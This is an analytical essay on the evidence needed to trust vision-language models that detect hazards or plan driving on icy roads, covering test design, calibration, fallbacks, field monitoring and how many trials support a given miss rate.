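The case for trusting a VLM hazard detector should begin with a claim that tests could disprove. The claim might be that the detector gives the car enough warning to stop before at least 99% of stationary hazards, on paved roads with a friction coefficient (μ) between 0.1 and 0.3 and at speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h and μ = 0.1, a car with a reaction time of 1 s needs 158 m to stop, so the detector has to give 9.5 s of warning. Labelling the road "icy" would not by itself satisfy this claim.

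**Paired tests** would show whether the forecast changes with grip when the view stays the same. Engineers could photograph one stretch of road with and without clear ice, keeping the cars and light the same, and measure friction each time. Much of the equipment already exists: the car used in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* had a camera at the windscreen and an optical friction sensor on the bumper. The sensor's software calculates grip from the amounts of water, ice and snow it detects, so engineers should check its readings against real braking.

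If the two images are truly indistinguishable, a model cannot give the right forecast for both from the images alone. It should flag its forecasts as uncertain, or the car should slow down in both cases. If the model also receives the temperature or a friction reading, the pair tests whether it uses that information. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a VLM, and even good results would not show that the car brakes in time.

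**Track tests** fill that gap because they cover everything from the camera to the tyres. The car approaches a soft dummy on real ice, and engineers record when it begins to brake and where it stops. This is the most direct evidence that the system can stop on the surfaces tested. But ice on a track may be smoother and more even than ice on a public road, and a system can pass on a full sheet of ice but fail on scattered patches.

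**Held-out surfaces** are kinds of surface, such as frost or refrozen slush, that developers leave out of training and use only for testing. Testing on them shows whether the model can handle surfaces it wasn't trained on. SMIRK's developers did this with people, keeping a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final check. The detector found the child in 94% of images and the construction worker in 99.9%, although most of the misses were beyond the 80 m range that the requirements covered.

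A surface that developers hold out for testing may still have appeared in the VLM's original training data. Held-out tests also cover only the surfaces someone thought to include.

**Calibrated uncertainty** means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 90% confidence ranges for μ, about 90% of them should contain the measured value. Developers need to check this separately on ice. If ice made up 1% of the tests, ranges that were right 90.7% of the time on ordinary roads and only 20% of the time on ice would still average 90%. Good calibration shows that the model's uncertainty is informative on surfaces like those tested. It doesn't ensure that the car responds to that uncertainty or that the model will be uncertain about a surface it has never encountered.

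SMIRK has a related safeguard that rejects images unlike its training data. In the final tests, this cut false detections within 80 m from 0.21 to 0.015 per 100 images, but it raised missed pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2% because SMIRK does not brake when it rejects an image. Not braking may be sensible for a system that must avoid needless sudden stops, but on icy roads the safer response to an unfamiliar surface is usually to slow down gently. This kind of check would probably miss black ice, which can look exactly like familiar dry road.

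Independent friction sensing could reveal mistakes that the camera cannot. An infrared sensor or wheel-slip measurement might show that the VLM had labelled ice as dry, and the car could then slow down for the next stretch. But even a perfect sensor with a range of 5 m could not prevent the first car from reaching the ice too fast. Tests would have to measure how often the sensor detects the VLM's errors, as well as its average accuracy.

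**Testing the fallback** shows whether the rest of the car can keep it safe when the VLM fails. Engineers would force the VLM to answer "dry" on an icy track, or to give no answer. A developer needs this evidence before claiming that other safeguards will catch an error. The fallback also has to be possible with the grip available. If a car travelling at 72 km/h on ice needs 204 m to brake, a fallback of "stop safely" is little use, so the car may have to drive more slowly whenever ice is likely. A successful test would not show that the fallback can handle several faults at once.

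**Field monitoring** checks whether the earlier tests were realistic. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that automated cars need careful monitoring because developers cannot foresee everything in an open environment. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that monitoring under ISO 21448 can include checking the estimate of remaining risk that the developer made at release. If a developer estimated a 1% miss rate and its cars then missed 60 of 2,000 hazards on ice, the estimate would be about three times too low, and the developer should restrict the cars while it investigates.

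Crash reports alone would not provide such figures. The cars should also record every time another sensor finds low grip on a road that the VLM labelled dry, even if no crash follows. Monitoring can't protect the first people affected by a fault, though, and it misses errors that no sensor detects.

All this evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests can support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. For a VLM, the prompt should count as part of that version, because rewording a description can change the results considerably. A developer that uses another company's model over the internet would also need to prevent that company from updating the model unannounced.

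### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the detector faces n independent hazards on ice and misses none. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below p at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to make this probability no more than 5%:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of hazards, a developer needs 299 trials without a miss. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the detector misses one hazard, the developer needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% claim.

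*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean the system's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, the developer must also state how likely different failure rates seemed before the test.

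Such prior beliefs could reduce the amount of testing needed if there were good reasons for them. But a later version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), warns that when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those beliefs. The researchers therefore start from the beliefs a developer can justify and calculate the least favourable result consistent with them. Developers have so little prior evidence about VLMs on ice that they could justify only weak beliefs.

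A developer can also pass by trying repeatedly. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. If the developer ran the series ten times without changing the detector, the chance of at least one perfect series would be about 40%. The safety case should therefore report every series, including those that failed.

The formula also assumes that each trial provides new information. Running the same simulation 299 times may produce 299 nearly identical results, especially if the ice always has the same texture and friction. Thirty stops on a real track in one morning share the same ice, tyres, light and temperature. If the detector can recognize that ice, it may pass all 30 and still fail at another site.

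Statisticians often use a rough correction for trials that come in groups:

**effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)**

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical results. With 300 stops over ten mornings and r = 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 19. Nineteen trials without a failure support the claim that the miss rate is below about 15%, not 1%.

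Yang and colleagues report 54 successful emergency-braking runs for VLM-CASE, including repeats of its 18 scenarios. If all the runs were independent, they would support a failure rate below about 5.4% at 95% confidence. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be about 15%.

Other results suggest that the repeats added little information. On snow with no car ahead, the two comparison controllers succeeded in all three repeats at the lowest speed on each map and failed in all three at every higher speed.

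SMIRK's final test set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated images would be. They come from 1,848 simulated walks by three computer-generated people. Each walk supplies about 110 images, taken a tenth of a second apart, so consecutive images usually look almost the same.

Developers can learn more from each trial by varying the site, weather, tyres, speed and obstacle. If a team tested at five sites on 60 icy mornings each winter and counted each site once per morning, it would have 300 trials a year. One winter without a failure would support a miss rate below 1%, but a rate below 0.1% would take ten such winters. Even these trials would be misleading if they left out black ice. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a more formal way to calculate confidence when tests may be correlated.

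Simulation is still useful for finding failures cheaply and deciding what to test on real ice. Engineers can learn from even one failure in a realistic simulation. A long series of successes is much weaker evidence because the simulator may leave out the condition that would cause a failure.

### Different evidence for an adviser, a limit-setter and a planner

A VLM that only gives advice needs the least evidence, provided that the car is safe without it. If it adds warnings to a system that already keeps a suitable speed on ice, the car still has its main protection when the VLM misses a hazard. It might then be enough to show a miss rate below 1% and a false-alarm rate low enough that people don't ignore the warnings. The developer must also show that nobody treats silence as a sign that the road is safe, because a driver who speeds up when there is no warning is relying on the VLM for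 safety.

The form of the advice also matters. *Vision and Language* reports that passenger-style written instructions reduced rare but severe planning errors, while adding CLIP's features directly to another planner did not improve its path. Engineers can also test an instruction such as "keep below 30 km/h because ice is likely" more easily, by checking whether the car followed it.

A VLM that sets limits on how a car drives needs stronger evidence because its errors change what the car may do. Labelling a dry road "snow" makes the car drive slowly, while labelling ice "dry" can cause a crash, so developers should report the two errors separately. They also need to measure the friction of real roads under each label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that VLM-CASE still needs these measurements, along with tests of whether its VLM works on real images.

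A developer would need much less evidence to justify trusting the VLM if temperature and recent weather set a cautious limit that the VLM could lower but never raise, because a wrong "dry" label would leave that limit in place. Letting the VLM raise the limit on cold, dry roads would require much better evidence that it almost never labels ice as dry. A miss rate below 0.1% would then be a more suitable target than 1%.

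A planner needs the most evidence because its output is the car's path. Correct answers about ice would be weak evidence without closed-loop trials in which the car brakes and steers on real ice. The trials should include bends, slopes and changes of surface, since a planner can fail in many more ways than a detector that gives a warning.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for such a case. The paper applies its method to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator and follows spoken-style instructions. Its reusable arguments cover the claims that the system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. It breaks these claims down into nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking, speeding up and reversing.

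None of the nine specifies the road surface, but the surface can determine whether an instruction is safe. Speeding up to 70 km/h may be fine on dry asphalt but dangerous on ice. A safety case for winter roads would therefore need to test the planner in each situation at different levels of grip, including levels on both sides of the point where the correct decision changes. In the example with an obstacle 60 m ahead, the car can stop from 35 km/h even when μ is 0.1. A sound planner should refuse an instruction to go much faster there, and an independent speed limit should hold the car back if the planner doesn't refuse.
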